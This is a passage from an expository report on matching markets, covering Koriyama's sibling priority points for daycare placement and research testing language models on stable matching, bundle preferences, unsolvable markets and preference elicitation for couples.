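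The form has a free-text box where parents can describe preferences like these. According to municipal staff, only two of the 128 families applying for two children in 2025 used it to ask for a more flexible ordering. Perhaps the defaults suited nearly everyone, but some parents may not have known what the software would assume. Sun and colleagues report that families elsewhere commonly wrote out their own rankings, which suggests that the design of the form affects how much parents say.

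A constraint solver then computes a matching that is stable for the completed rankings but may not be stable for the real ones. Suppose the Itos allow separate centres, need two places, and prefer AB to BB because Emi's friends are at A. Centre A has room for Emi but not for Jun, and B has room for both. ChilmAI sends both children to B. This matching is stable for the stored rankings, even though the family would rather have AB and neither centre has a reason to object.

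The parents could get AB by leaving B off Emi's list, but if A then had no room for her, neither child would get a place. The form records the family's wish for two places but not their finer preference about where those places should be.

### What a split placement costs

Kuno and colleagues estimated how much families mind having their children at different daycare centres. They used anonymised daycare applications from the city of Koriyama from 2022 to 2025, and based the estimates on 1,273 families who applied in 2025. Of these, 934 applied for one child and had no other child in licensed daycare, 128 applied for two children, and 211 applied for one child who had a sibling already enrolled.

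In their model, the value to a family of placing one child at centre d and another at centre d′ is

u₁(d) + u₂(d′) − κ × distance − Γ × [d ≠ d′] + ε.

The first two terms are the values of the centres for each child. Distance is the length of the shortest trip from home to both centres, and κ is the cost of a kilometre. The bracket equals 1 if the children attend different centres and 0 otherwise, so Γ is the cost of a split beyond the extra travel. The last term, ε, covers random differences in taste. The estimation has three main steps:

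1. Find the lowest score that won a place in each age group at each full centre.
2. List the combinations of centres for which a family's children had high enough scores.
3. Assume that the family got its favourite combination from this list, and look for values of κ, Γ and the other quantities that best explain all the placements.

Placements alone don't show whether parents wanted siblings together or liked the same centre for each child, so the researchers also used the forms. They assumed that parents who required one centre preferred no new places to a split between centres on their lists, and that parents who allowed splits preferred the split. They also measured siblings' shared tastes by how similar the children's lists were.

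The resulting estimates are 4.526 for Γ and 0.981 for κ, so a family in which the mother isn't employed and nobody is on parental leave dislikes a split placement as much as 4.61 extra kilometres of commuting. The equivalent distance is about 4.0 km if the mother is employed and 4.8 km if she is also on leave, but the data can't reliably distinguish these groups. All three figures are well above the 2.27 km that families travelled on average.

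The estimate is imprecise, with a reported standard error that implies a range of roughly 2 to 7 km. The estimate barely changes when the researchers use only one of the two kinds of information from the forms. A burden of this size is plausible, because centres differ in schedules, events and daily paperwork as well as location. Moriwaki also recalls the death of a two-year-old in Kishiwada, near Osaka, whose father took her two sisters to one centre and forgot to take her to another.

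A more basic weakness is that the method assumes the placements were stable under families' real preferences. ChilmAI had only the completed rankings, so the Itos' placement at B would count as evidence that they preferred B. The estimate therefore can't be used to measure how often the software filled in a comparison wrongly.

The researchers then fitted a second model that treats each child as a separate applicant, and used both models to estimate the value of the extra priority that Koriyama had introduced for siblings. For families applying for two children, the average gain was equivalent to 1.214 km of commuting under the joint model and 0.883 km, or 27% less, under the individual model.

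The individual model's estimates are wrong because it attributes families' choices to the wrong preferences. When parents accept a distant centre to keep their children together, it treats them as not minding the travel, so its estimate of κ is 17% lower. When they turn down a split placement, it can treat them as placing little value on daycare. But its average gain across all families is 0.034 km, almost the same as the joint model's 0.032 km, because its losses for the other families are also smaller.

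The 27% figure measures how much two models' estimates of families' benefit differ for the same placements. It doesn't measure how much benefit families would lose if an allocator ignored the link between siblings, because that would also change where the children go.

Only 0.039 km of the 1.214 km gain comes from avoiding splitting siblings between centres. Most of it comes from more places and better centres. This makes sense if parents who can't get both children into one centre usually refuse to send them to different ones. For these families, the harm from lacking priority is that neither child gets a place, and a count of separated siblings would not include them.

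### Extra points for siblings

In September 2022 Koriyama agreed to let CyberAgent analyse its past placements and look for better rules, as Koriyama City (2022) announced. Moriwaki reports that in simulations about 180 extra points closed the gap between siblings who wanted one centre and single applicants. The city chose from a menu of simulated options, and the new points applied to places starting in April 2024:

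| Situation | Old points | New points |
|---|---|---|
| Siblings of different ages apply together | 0 | 160 |
| Siblings of the same age apply together | 0 | 200 |
| A sibling already has a licensed place | 25 | 160 |
| One child applies, and a parent is absent, ill, disabled or caring for a relative | 0 | 160 |

The rule in the last row protects families who would otherwise have fallen behind because of the sibling points. Parents get these points for applying for siblings together, whether or not they require a single centre, so exaggerating their wish for a single centre would not raise their score.

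The observed results are mixed. These are the shares of applying children in each group, with the number of vacant places in the city:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied with a sibling: got a place | 45% | 69% | 69% | 87% |
| Applied with a sibling: all at one centre | 39% | 62% | 59% | 77% |
| Had an enrolled sibling: got that centre | 73% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| No sibling applying or enrolled: got a place | 68% | 77% | 71% | 78% |
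| Vacant places | 1,874 | 1,756 | 1,417 | 1,518 |

Joint placement fell slightly in 2024, the first year of the new points, but the city also had 19% fewer vacant places. Children applying with a sibling had been 8 percentage points less likely to get a place than those with no sibling applying or enrolled. The gap shrank to 2 points in 2024, and in 2025 children applying with a sibling were 9 points more likely to get a place. This suggests the priority helped, but the large rise in 2025 can't be due to new points because the main bonuses hadn't changed. The rise coincided with the switch to ChilmAI.

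To isolate the effect of the points, Kuno and colleagues simulated placements for the 2025 applicants under the old rules, keeping the software and the families' lists the same. Of the 128 families applying for two children, 10 got more places in the actual placements than in the simulation, and one got fewer. That would raise the share of these children with a place by about 3 to 7 percentage points, much less than the 18-point rise observed between 2023 and 2025. The rest of the rise presumably came from changes in the applicants, the vacancies and the software.

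### The cost to other families

Families applying for one child, with no other child enrolled, lost the equivalent of 0.089 km of commuting on average. Of these 934 families, 17 lost a place because of the new points and 8 gained one. The average loss among the 17 was 2.9 km. Families with a child already enrolled lost 0.147 km on average, even though their bonus rose from 25 to 160 points, because families applying for two children gained even more priority.

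The city's press release had given more favorable results from its own simulation, in which placement rates rose for families with and without siblings and reached 100% for single parents and the others covered by the last row of the points table. But the city compared actual placements from its old software with simulated ones, so part of the improvement may have come from the matching program. When Kuno and colleagues changed the points but not the program, the placement rate for children with no sibling applying or enrolled fell from 78.5% to 77.1%.

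In the simulations, average welfare was highest with bonuses of 345 points for siblings applying together and 370 for those joining an enrolled sibling, more than twice what the city chose. These bonuses raised joint placement among families applying for two children from 76.6% to 85.2%, but reduced the placement rate for children with no sibling applying or enrolled to 75.6%. The simulations assume that parents would fill in the same forms under every rule. Some might change their lists, although the city publishes only rough information about vacancies, which makes it hard for parents to work out how misstating their preferences would help them.

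Whether the extra points for siblings are fair depends on whether families with similar needs should have similar chances of a place or equal positions in the queue. Koriyama wanted similar chances, which means giving siblings extra points because they need two places at once. One argument for equal positions is that parents who insist on one centre have chosen to accept a lower chance. A family with 430 points and no bonus was ahead of 57% of applicants in 2023 but only 39% in 2024. Britain's school admissions watchdog warned of a similar problem in 2013, saying that top priority for siblings could disadvantage first-born children.

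There is a strong case for giving siblings some bonus, because placing them in different daycares is hard on families, and the average gain for families with two applicants is much larger than the average loss for others. The welfare-maximising bonus is harder to justify. Welfare here is an average measured in kilometres, so small gains for many families can offset one family's loss of its place, however badly that family needed care.

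Most of this evidence comes from people connected to the supplier. Moriwaki and Takenami worked at CyberAgent, which helped design the points and sells the software, and the company's researchers also took part in the earlier tests. Kuno is at the University of Tokyo, whose market design centre advised on the project. Still, the three report results unfavourable to the reform, including the losses for other families. CyberAgent has published its matching algorithm, but the application data are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the estimates.

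## Tests of language models on matching problems

Koriyama's software works from a fixed form, so its designers decided in advance how to represent a family's wishes. A language model that handles the whole task must generate that representation itself, often from a few sentences of text. In 2025 researchers began testing how well such models match people, using markets in which nobody had joint preferences.

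### Markets of single applicants

Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025), in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, gave seven models 300 markets with 10, 20 or 50 people on each side. Half the markets had random rankings. In the other half, everyone on one side ranked the other side in the same order, which leaves only one stable matching and makes it easy to find. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding a stable matching in 68% of all markets. But it solved only 8% of the random markets with 50 people a side, and the other six models solved none of them.

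The models used deferred acceptance without being told to, and spelling out its steps made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 99.7% of simple questions about the rankings correctly, such as which of two candidates someone prefers. The difficulty was the length of the task. Deferred acceptance takes roughly 200 proposals in a random market of this size, so a model that handled each one correctly 99% of the time would finish without a mistake only about 13% of the time.

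Repairing a matching was no easier than building one. Given a matching with a single blocking pair in a market with 50 people a side, even the best models often returned a matching with several. Extra training on worked solutions raised QwQ-32B's success rate from 24% to 100% on markets with 20 people a side, but the model still solved none with 50.

In *Reasoning with Preference Constraints*, Fauchard, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 369 college admission problems with 5 to 20 students. On the smaller problems, they also told most of the models which requirements an answer had failed and let them try up to five times. With one style of prompt, the share of stable answers rose from 92% without feedback to 99% on the last attempt for QwQ-32B, and from 5% to 11% for Llama 70B. Qwen 7B respected the colleges' capacities more often after feedback but created more blocking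 pairs.

In a third test, from *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), the agent is not shown the preferences. It proposes an assignment of workers to tasks, is told of one or more problems with it, and tries again, up to 100 times. This resembles office scheduling, where people are quicker to complain about a bad timetable than to rank every possible one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved all 12 of the easiest markets, o4-mini solved 10, and three other models solved one or two each. No model solved any of the harder markets.

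These results are now mainly of historical interest, and a short program can match single applicants. With joint preferences, an assistant must also notice when people's individual rankings don't determine which combination they prefer, and recognise when no stable matching exists.

### Comparing bundles

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang tested both abilities in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (August 2026). They usually asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B 30 questions each of a given type.

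Suppose someone ranks four dishes in the order pizza, sushi, burgers, salad. The correct answer on the test is that they prefer pizza and burgers to sushi and salad, because they rank pizza above sushi and burgers above salad. But the ranking doesn't show whether they prefer pizza and salad to sushi and burgers, because the first pair contains both the best dish and the worst. The correct answer in that case is that one can't tell.

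With rankings of 50 items, the models gave these answers:

| Model | Correct when the ranking settles the question | Correct when it doesn't | Chose the bundle with the best item when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 17% | 83% |

Rankings with ties or missing items produced much the same pattern. Each model stated that it was making an assumption in at most 17% of its responses, and applied the best-item rule without saying so in 70% to 100%. The models kept to the rule even when choosing between one highly ranked item and a bundle of about 20 lower-ranked ones. Describing the ranking in ordinary sentences, as the preferences of a person choosing a meal, didn't help the two models that Hosseini and colleagues tested this way.

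This rule can fail for couples. A model that looked for the best single job would send the couple in Roth's lecture to Boston, although they would be happier in New York. ChilmAI also fills in comparisons that parents haven't made, but its rules are written down, so parents and officials can object to them. If a language model fills in comparisons without telling the couple, its guess is recorded as their own answer, and the link between the partners' preferences is lost when those preferences are reported.

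The perfect scores on settled questions don't show that a model can judge the preferences of couples who want to live together. The test assumes responsive preferences, which means that replacing one item in a bundle with a better one always improves the bundle. If Dana and Eli each preferred Boston to New York, the test would rank one job in each city above two jobs in New York, even if they wanted to live together.

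Hosseini and colleagues tried several ways of making the models more careful. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of them:

| Prompt | GPT-5.2, settled | GPT-5.2, unsettled | GPT-OSS, settled | GPT-OSS, unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Multiple choice, including "not enough information" | 97% | 0% | 83% | 37% |
| General warning against assuming an answer | 43% | 80% | 73% | 63% |
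| Warning about this kind of comparison | 73% | 27% | 27% | 93% |
| Worked examples | 93% | 10% | 97% | 83% |

Most of the warnings replaced one error with another. A model that had never expressed uncertainty began to express it about questions that the ranking did settle. Worked examples worked well for GPT-OSS, but the benefit was narrow. On questions about an item missing from the ranking, three of the models were right at least 83% of the time after seeing examples of that kind, but were never right after seeing examples about bundles.

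Hosseini and colleagues conclude that users can't rely on prompts, because they don't know in advance which warning they need. This is less of a problem for a company that builds an assistant for couples, since it knows what kind of comparison will come up and can supply suitable examples. It would still have to test the model it uses, because the examples helped GPT-5.2 very little.

A couple may also state a few comparisons between pairs of jobs and expect the assistant to infer the rest. For example, if they prefer the first pair to the second and the second to the third, they also prefer the first to the third. Hosseini and colleagues tested this kind of inference with 100 items and 150 stated comparisons. When a chain of nine items determined the answer, Claude and Gemini always found it, but GPT-5.2 did so only 17% of the time. When no chain existed, GPT-5.2 recognised this 97% of the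 time. Claude never did, and usually picked the item that had won more of its other comparisons. A short program can follow such chains without error, so an assistant has little reason to work them out by reading.

### Recognising that no solution exists

Hosseini and colleagues created markets without a solution by using ties in preferences and a stricter definition of stability. Under the usual definition, a doctor and a hospital block a matching only if both would be happier together. A matching is super-stable if no doctor and hospital who are not matched to each other would both be at least as happy together as they are now. If two doctors and two hospitals are all indifferent between their options, no super-stable matching exists, because either way of pairing them leaves a doctor and a hospital who would be just as happy together.

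The researchers gave each model 30 solvable and 30 unsolvable markets of each size, and told it to return an empty answer if it found that no solution existed. The results for super-stability were:

| Model | People on each side | Solvable: found a solution | Solvable: returned no usable matching | Unsolvable: correctly said so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 87% | 3% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 23% | 60% | 73% |
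| GPT-OSS 120B | 10 | 3% | 80% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0% | 13% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 0% | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30 | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 0% | 43% | 53% |

The last column is misleading on its own, because a program that always returned an empty answer would score 100% there. In the larger markets, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS came close to doing so. Only GPT-5.2 in the smaller markets did well on both kinds of problem. To test whether an assistant can recognise an impossible request, an evaluator therefore has to include similar requests that are possible.

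GPT-5.2 often explained why no solution existed by showing that one pair had to be together, that this forced another pair, and so on until two requirements conflicted. Hosseini and colleagues report that every such conclusion was correct, but they counted these arguments in the unsolvable markets, where the conclusion could not be wrong. The many empty answers in solvable markets are better evidence of how far to trust the model's claim that no solution exists.

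The wording of the prompt affected the results as much as the market did. When the prompt didn't mention that a solution might not exist, GPT-5.2 never explicitly reported that there was none in 180 attempts at unsolvable problems. It produced a matching anyway or returned unusable output. An assistant for couples therefore needs explicit permission to report that no solution exists, and someone has to check how often it does so when there is one.

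The bias reversed when the models only had to choose from a list of candidates. No model picked "none of the above" when a correct candidate was present. When no candidate was correct, GPT-5.2 picked that option 61% of the time, Gemini 59%, GPT-OSS 56% and Claude 3%. In the remaining cases, the models tended to choose a candidate that met a weaker standard than the one requested. An assistant might therefore give up too readily when building a schedule itself, but approve an inadequate one from a shortlist.

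Hosseini and colleagues also asked the models for a matching without saying what standard it should meet. The models mostly used deferred acceptance, which is sensible for single applicants but would ignore the link between the partners' preferences if it were run on a couple's individual lists. The tests included no couples, so we don't know whether mentioning one would have changed the models' choice of algorithm.

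### Feedback and code

Hosseini and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS do better after seeing some of their mistakes. They gave each model up to three attempts per market and listed some of the blocking pairs after each wrong matching. The markets were the smallest in which each model had begun to fail, with 30 people on each side for GPT-5.2 and 10 for GPT-OSS.

This feedback barely improved the matchings. Both models tended to begin with an empty answer, which has no blocking pairs to point out, and telling them that a solution existed rarely helped. Feedback worked much better on a different problem, in which people trade houses they already own. The models usually proposed an allocation at the start, so the researchers could show them which group of owners would reject it. An assistant that learns from complaints likewise has to propose an arrangement before people can object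 to it.

Letting the models write and run programs helped far more. These are the success rates for super-stable matchings, with ten markets behind each figure and a limit of 20 minutes:

| People on each side | Claude, solvable | Claude, unsolvable | GPT-5.2, solvable | GPT-5.2, unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 30% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 10% |

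Ten markets are too few for small differences to mean much, but GPT-5.2's rise from 0% to 90% on solvable markets with 30 people a side is clearly real. In the smallest markets, GPT-5.2's programs tried every matching. With 30 people a side, they built a matching step by step and backtracked at dead ends. With 50, GPT-5.2 tried to write a known fast algorithm but left out a step, so the program wrongly reported that solvable markets had no solution.

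Claude's perfect score on unsolvable markets with 30 people on each side also calls for caution. Its programs ran deferred acceptance many times, breaking ties at random, and reported that no solution existed if they found none. Failing to find a solution this way does not prove that none exists, and the same method missed a solution in seven of the ten solvable markets.

Writing code removed the errors that came from reading long rankings, but it did not help when the ranking left a comparison between bundles unsettled. The models answered every such question wrong because they wrote their assumption into the program. Their programs often checked whether a matching existed, but never whether the ranking settled the comparison. This could be worse than a mistake in conversation, because in an assistant that places several hundred graduates, one line of code that ranks pairs of jobs by the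 better job would apply to every couple.

### From ties to couples

The unsolvable markets in these tests result from ties, which makes them easier in one respect than markets with couples. Fast algorithms exist for every matching problem that Hosseini and colleagues set, so a model could succeed by recalling the right one and writing it out correctly. No fast algorithm is known for markets with couples, where the problem is NP-complete. The tests also used random rankings, unlike those of real applicants.

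Newer models have overtaken all four that Hosseini and colleagues tested, and GPT-5.2 ran at a medium reasoning setting. A limited search of research papers found no similar test of the strongest models of late 2026, and no test with couples or teams. The findings about failures in larger markets will probably date fastest, because success there depends on carrying out long procedures accurately. The bundle result may last longer. GPT-5.2 could compare bundles well when the ranking determined which was better, so it had the skill but failed to notice when a fact was missing. Whether newer models notice is an open question that would be easy to test.

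### Passing the problem to a solver

A model can translate what people want into conditions and pass them to a constraint solver instead of computing the matching itself. Some of GPT-5.2's programs for house trading did this. Using a solver avoids the errors that come from working through hundreds of steps, and markets with 50 people a side are small for the solvers described earlier. It also makes a report that no suitable matching exists more trustworthy, because a solver that finishes without finding one has proved that there is none, however the user worded the request. If the solver runs out of time, the assistant should say that the question is still open.

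But the solver takes the stated preferences as given. Consider a variant of the market with c1, c2 and s, in which s now prefers h2 to h1. The couple still wants c1 at h1 and c2 at h2, or no jobs at all. Hospital h1 still prefers c1 to s, and h2 still prefers s to c2. A model might write the conditions in three ways:

| Conditions the model writes | What the solver returns |
|---|---|
| Stability for c1 and c2 as separate applicants | c1 at h1, s at h2, c2 without a job |
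| The same, plus a rule that the couple gets both jobs or neither | No solution |
| Stability for the couple as one applicant for a pair of jobs | s at h2, couple without jobs |

Only the last row is right. The separate conditions split the couple, as deferred acceptance on individual lists would. With the extra rule, the solver reports that a solvable market has no solution, although the rule looks like a repair. This happens because one condition still requires c1 to be at h1, since each is the other's first choice, and the rule then requires c2 to be at h2, which prefers s. In all three cases the solver's output is correct for the conditions it receives, so checking the solver wouldn't reveal the mistake.

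An organization can catch errors like these by comparing the model's conditions with a program that tries every matching in very small markets. Hosseini and colleagues checked their own scoring programs this way on 1,800 random markets with up to five people a side and found no disagreements. A similar check with couples would expose the faulty rule in the second row if the comparison program used the couple's ranking of pairs. It wouldn't reveal an error in that ranking, which only the couple could correct.

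*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) gave each participant a separate language-model agent. Results were generally more stable and efficient when the agents reported preferences to a fixed matching procedure than when they negotiated freely. The agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects do in comparable experiments. This is encouraging for systems that collect rankings from personal agents, but all the markets matched individuals one to one, so the study did not test joint preferences of couples or teams.

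In *Modeling and Solving Stable Matching under Probabilistic Preferences with Large Language Models* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a program runs the rounds of deferred acceptance while a language model predicts whether each person would accept a proposal. The program's question limits what the model can express. If the question is only whether Eli would take a job in Boston, the model cannot answer that it depends on Dana, even if it has that information.

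Whoever does the computing, somebody still has to choose the definition of stability and the fallback for markets without a stable matching.

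## Tests of language models that learn preferences over packages

An assistant can give a solver the right conditions only if it knows which combinations a couple prefers, but a complete ranking is long. If each partner would consider k places or having no place, the couple has (k + 1)² − 1 combinations to rank, not counting the one where neither gets a place. With ten places each, that is 120 combinations. Ranking them would take about 660 answers of the form "this pair rather than that one", even if the assistant chose its questions perfectly. Three friends with ten places each would have 1,330 combinations, and four would have 14,640.

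The residency match lets couples list as many pairs of programs as they want, while Koriyama's form has two questions and software fills in the rest. Researchers have begun to test a compromise in which people describe what they want in their own words and a language model infers the missing comparisons. This could save couples a lot of work, but only if the model predicts their preferences better than the models that ranked bundles by their best item.

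### Languages for packages

Economists have studied the same problem in combinatorial auctions, where people bid for packages of items. Someone bidding on 20 items might have to value more than a million packages. A couple with ten possible jobs each has far fewer to value, because each partner can hold only one job. Auctioneers therefore give bidders a compact language for stating their values. UBC's lecture notes *Combinatorial Auctions* describe two basic ones. In both, the bidder lists packages and their values. With an OR bid, the bidder will take any number of the listed packages that don't overlap, and their values add up. With an XOR bid, the bidder wants at most one of the listed packages.

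Couples need XOR bids. Suppose Dana and Eli bid their earlier scores, 10 for two Boston jobs and 8 for two New York jobs. If both had offers in both cities, an OR bid would value the four offers at 18, although neither can work in two cities at once. An XOR bid would value them at 10, the score for the Boston pair. The residency match's lists of pairs are in effect XOR bids with ranks instead of values.

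XOR bids can express any preferences for which an extra item never makes a package worse, but a bidder may have to list nearly every combination of items. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) explains that practical auction languages therefore restrict what bidders can report, while other methods use selected questions instead of collecting every value.

### A proxy that questions a bidder

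Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, gave each bidder in a simulated auction a proxy, a program that questions the bidder and bids for them. Their benchmark was a method from Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying learning algorithms to preference elicitation*, which treats a person's preferences as an unknown function to learn from examples. The proxy starts with an empty XOR bid and extends it as follows:

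1. The auctioneer finds the division of items with the highest total value according to the current bids. Each bidder's price for a package is the value in their own bid.
2. The proxy asks its bidder whether they are happy with their package at these prices or would prefer another.
3. If they prefer another, the proxy asks what it is worth. It then removes one item at a time, asks for the value again, and leaves out any item that makes no difference.
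4. The proxy adds the remaining package to its bid, and the auction runs another round. It ends when everyone is satisfied.

Suppose a bidder would pay $500 for a tablet, a stylus and headphones. Without the headphones, the package is still worth $500, so the proxy leaves them out. Without the stylus it is worth $350, and without the tablet $40, so the proxy keeps both. The proxy has found that the tablet and stylus are complements, worth $110 more together than separately. The same steps would show that a Boston job is worth much more to Dana if Eli also has a job there.

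This method eventually learns a consistent bidder's values exactly, but it asks many questions. Huang and colleagues replaced parts of it with a language model and counted how many exchanges with each bidder the auction needed to reach 75% of the highest possible total value:

| Proxy | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|
| Classical algorithm | About 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | About 10 |
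| Language model also estimates the value of other packages | 4 |
| The same, but it begins with an open question in ordinary language | 2 |

The saving came from estimating values that the bidder hadn't given, since letting the model choose the questions didn't help by itself. The proxy reduces each estimate by a quarter, because an overestimate could make the bidder pay more for a package than it is worth to them.

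Estimates aren't enough to learn someone's preferences exactly, so Huang and colleagues also built a hybrid that uses the conversational method for ten rounds and then switches to the classical algorithm. After the switch, it cuts the remaining estimates by 5% a round, so that the bidder's own answers gradually replace them. The hybrid estimated the bidder's preferences more accurately for the first 50 exchanges, but the classical algorithm finished learning the exact values about ten exchanges sooner. An assistant for couples could also keep its guesses separate from the couple's answers, which would let it check the guesses that affect the matching.

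No people took part in these auctions. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of 27 bidders and valued all 64 packages of six items for each of them, and a program made sure that adding an item never lowered a package's value. The same model ran the proxies. The descriptions included dollar values for some packages and a procedure for valuing the others, so the answer to one open question could reveal a lot. A person might give a much vaguer answer and take longer to write it than to name a price, yet each would count as one exchange. The experiment shows that the method needs a fifth as many exchanges to reach a rough result with articulate, consistent bidders, but it didn't test how much work people would save.

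### One description and 300 comparisons

Business schools such as Wharton assign course places with a system called Course Match. Students score each course and can add a bonus or penalty for a pair of courses. If each partner in a couple were considering ten jobs, the couple could express any ranking of job pairs this way with 20 scores and up to 100 adjustments, but three friends could not express a bonus that applies only when all three are together. In laboratory experiments, students made little use of the adjustments and sometimes made errors.

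In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added a written description to this form. A student might write that two courses go well together or ask for a free day. A language model then answers about 300 questions on the student's behalf about which of two schedules the student would prefer. A neural network learns from the form and these answers to predict the value of every schedule. The language model must list the courses and the relevant preferences, complements and substitutes before it answers, a step that raised its accuracy from 60% to 72%.

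At that rate about 84 of the 300 answers are wrong. The system copes partly by choosing useful questions. It draws two plausible versions of the student's values and compares the best schedule under one with the best under the other, so it concentrates on schedules the student might actually want. The other safeguard is in how the network learns. If p is the probability that the network gives to a recorded answer, the usual penalty is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. A few wrong answers can therefore distort the result badly. Soumalias and colleagues used a penalty of the form

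(1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1,

which can never exceed 1/q. They proved that if the model answers correctly more than half the time, the student's true values are among those that minimise the total penalty.

In practice the model has to do better than that. The researchers simulated models of different accuracy and compared each student's schedule with the one the form alone would have produced:

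| Accuracy of the answers | Average change in the schedule's value | Students better off |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% | 84.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% | 71.9% |
| 60% | +4.3% | 52.9% |
| 55% | −14.2% | 26.1% |

These simulations also assumed that errors were independent. If a model consistently judges a pair of jobs by the better one, its errors will all be biased in the same direction and the network will learn the wrong preference. A model could be 72% accurate overall and still fail almost completely on the comparisons that matter most to a couple. A developer should therefore measure accuracy separately for cases where one partner's job reverses the other's preference.

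With real language models, the method raised the average value of a student's schedule by 19.3%, or by 8.3% with the usual penalty. When students answered 20 of these questions themselves, the average value rose by 14.2%. But 26% of students got a worse schedule than with the form alone. When students made about half as many mistakes on the form, the gain shrank to 3.9%, which could have been chance.

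The students were simulated too. A language model turned each student's numerical preferences into a paragraph, and every course had unlimited places, so the students didn't compete for them. Soumalias and colleagues say a system based on their method would need careful study before anyone used it.

### Simulated users and real ones

In simulations, researchers know the true value of every package, so they can compare methods on identical users and measure exactly how much each gets wrong. With a real couple, nobody has a correct ranking of all 120 combinations to check against. But researchers can't learn from simulated users whether real people could describe their preferences or would have the patience to correct a proxy's mistakes.

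Simulated users also tend to make the task too easy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more complete information at the start, and made the AI agents look more successful than they were with people. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated customer who supplies a phone number before the agent asks for it. A simulated Eli who mentioned Dana in his first sentence would remove the hardest part of the test, which is finding out that his preferences depend on hers.

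Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Their simulations overestimated performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct the results.

An experiment with real people suggests that written descriptions convey preferences less well than choices do. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of their later choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the instructions. Two earlier choices were as informative as the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the full set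 of choices, so the difficulty was mostly in putting preferences into words. The simulated students in Soumalias and colleagues' study probably described themselves better than real students would, because their paragraphs were written by a language model that was given exact numbers.

An assistant could therefore ask Dana and Eli to choose between a few pairs of jobs as well as describe what they want. It shouldn't rely on choices alone, because instructions worked better for about a quarter of the participants. It also shouldn't let the couple pick the method, because people did no better than chance at picking the method that predicted them more accurately. The exact percentages won't apply to couples choosing jobs, because each participant chose alone and lotteries are simpler than packages of jobs.

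### Preferences that form during a conversation

These methods also assume that people already know what they want. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, tested AI agents with simulated shoppers who don't. Each shopper has a target item but is aware of only some of the features that distinguish it. The agent can bring out some preferences, such as a price limit, just by asking. Others form only when the shopper sees examples, and some need an explanation, perhaps of how two fabrics differ. After up to five turns, the agent searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then chooses one, using only the preferences formed so far.

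Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but after a conversation the shopper ended up with the target only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% for clothes, films or books. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% when questions could reveal every preference, but 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations. The researchers deliberately made the shoppers difficult by making their initial requests just too vague for a search to find the target.

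The models asked many questions, but none explained technical features without being asked. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. The models showed examples, but often described only the features the shopper had mentioned. Replacing these descriptions with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate from 36% to 46%, so part of the problem is easy to fix. All five models are now dated, and newer ones may converse better.

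Saracay and colleagues tested their account of shoppers on 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. Everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. They could state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Any written preference counted, so we don't know whether these preferences would have lasted until a purchase.

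Couples may also lack information they need. Dana and Eli may not know that the match could send them to different cities for a preliminary year, and they can't give a useful answer about that until the assistant explains it. They might also agree that an hour's commute is fine, then change their minds when they see two actual hospitals on a map. An assistant that asks for a complete ranking at the start could record 120 answers that the couple would soon want to change.

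### When the partners disagree

The simulated bidders, students and shoppers each had one set of preferences, but Dana and Eli may each rank all 120 combinations differently. Dana might put two Boston jobs first and Eli two New York jobs, although both put living apart last. An assistant that stored both rankings would capture how each person's preference for a job depends on the other's job, but it wouldn't have a joint ranking to send to the clearinghouse. To produce one, it would have to learn how the couple settles disagreements, or whose ranking counts.

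Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what language models do in this position. Two people rate five options, and the model recommends one. Here is one of the cases, with names added. Each option could be a pair of jobs:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's rating | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Eli's rating | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
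| Lower of the two | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

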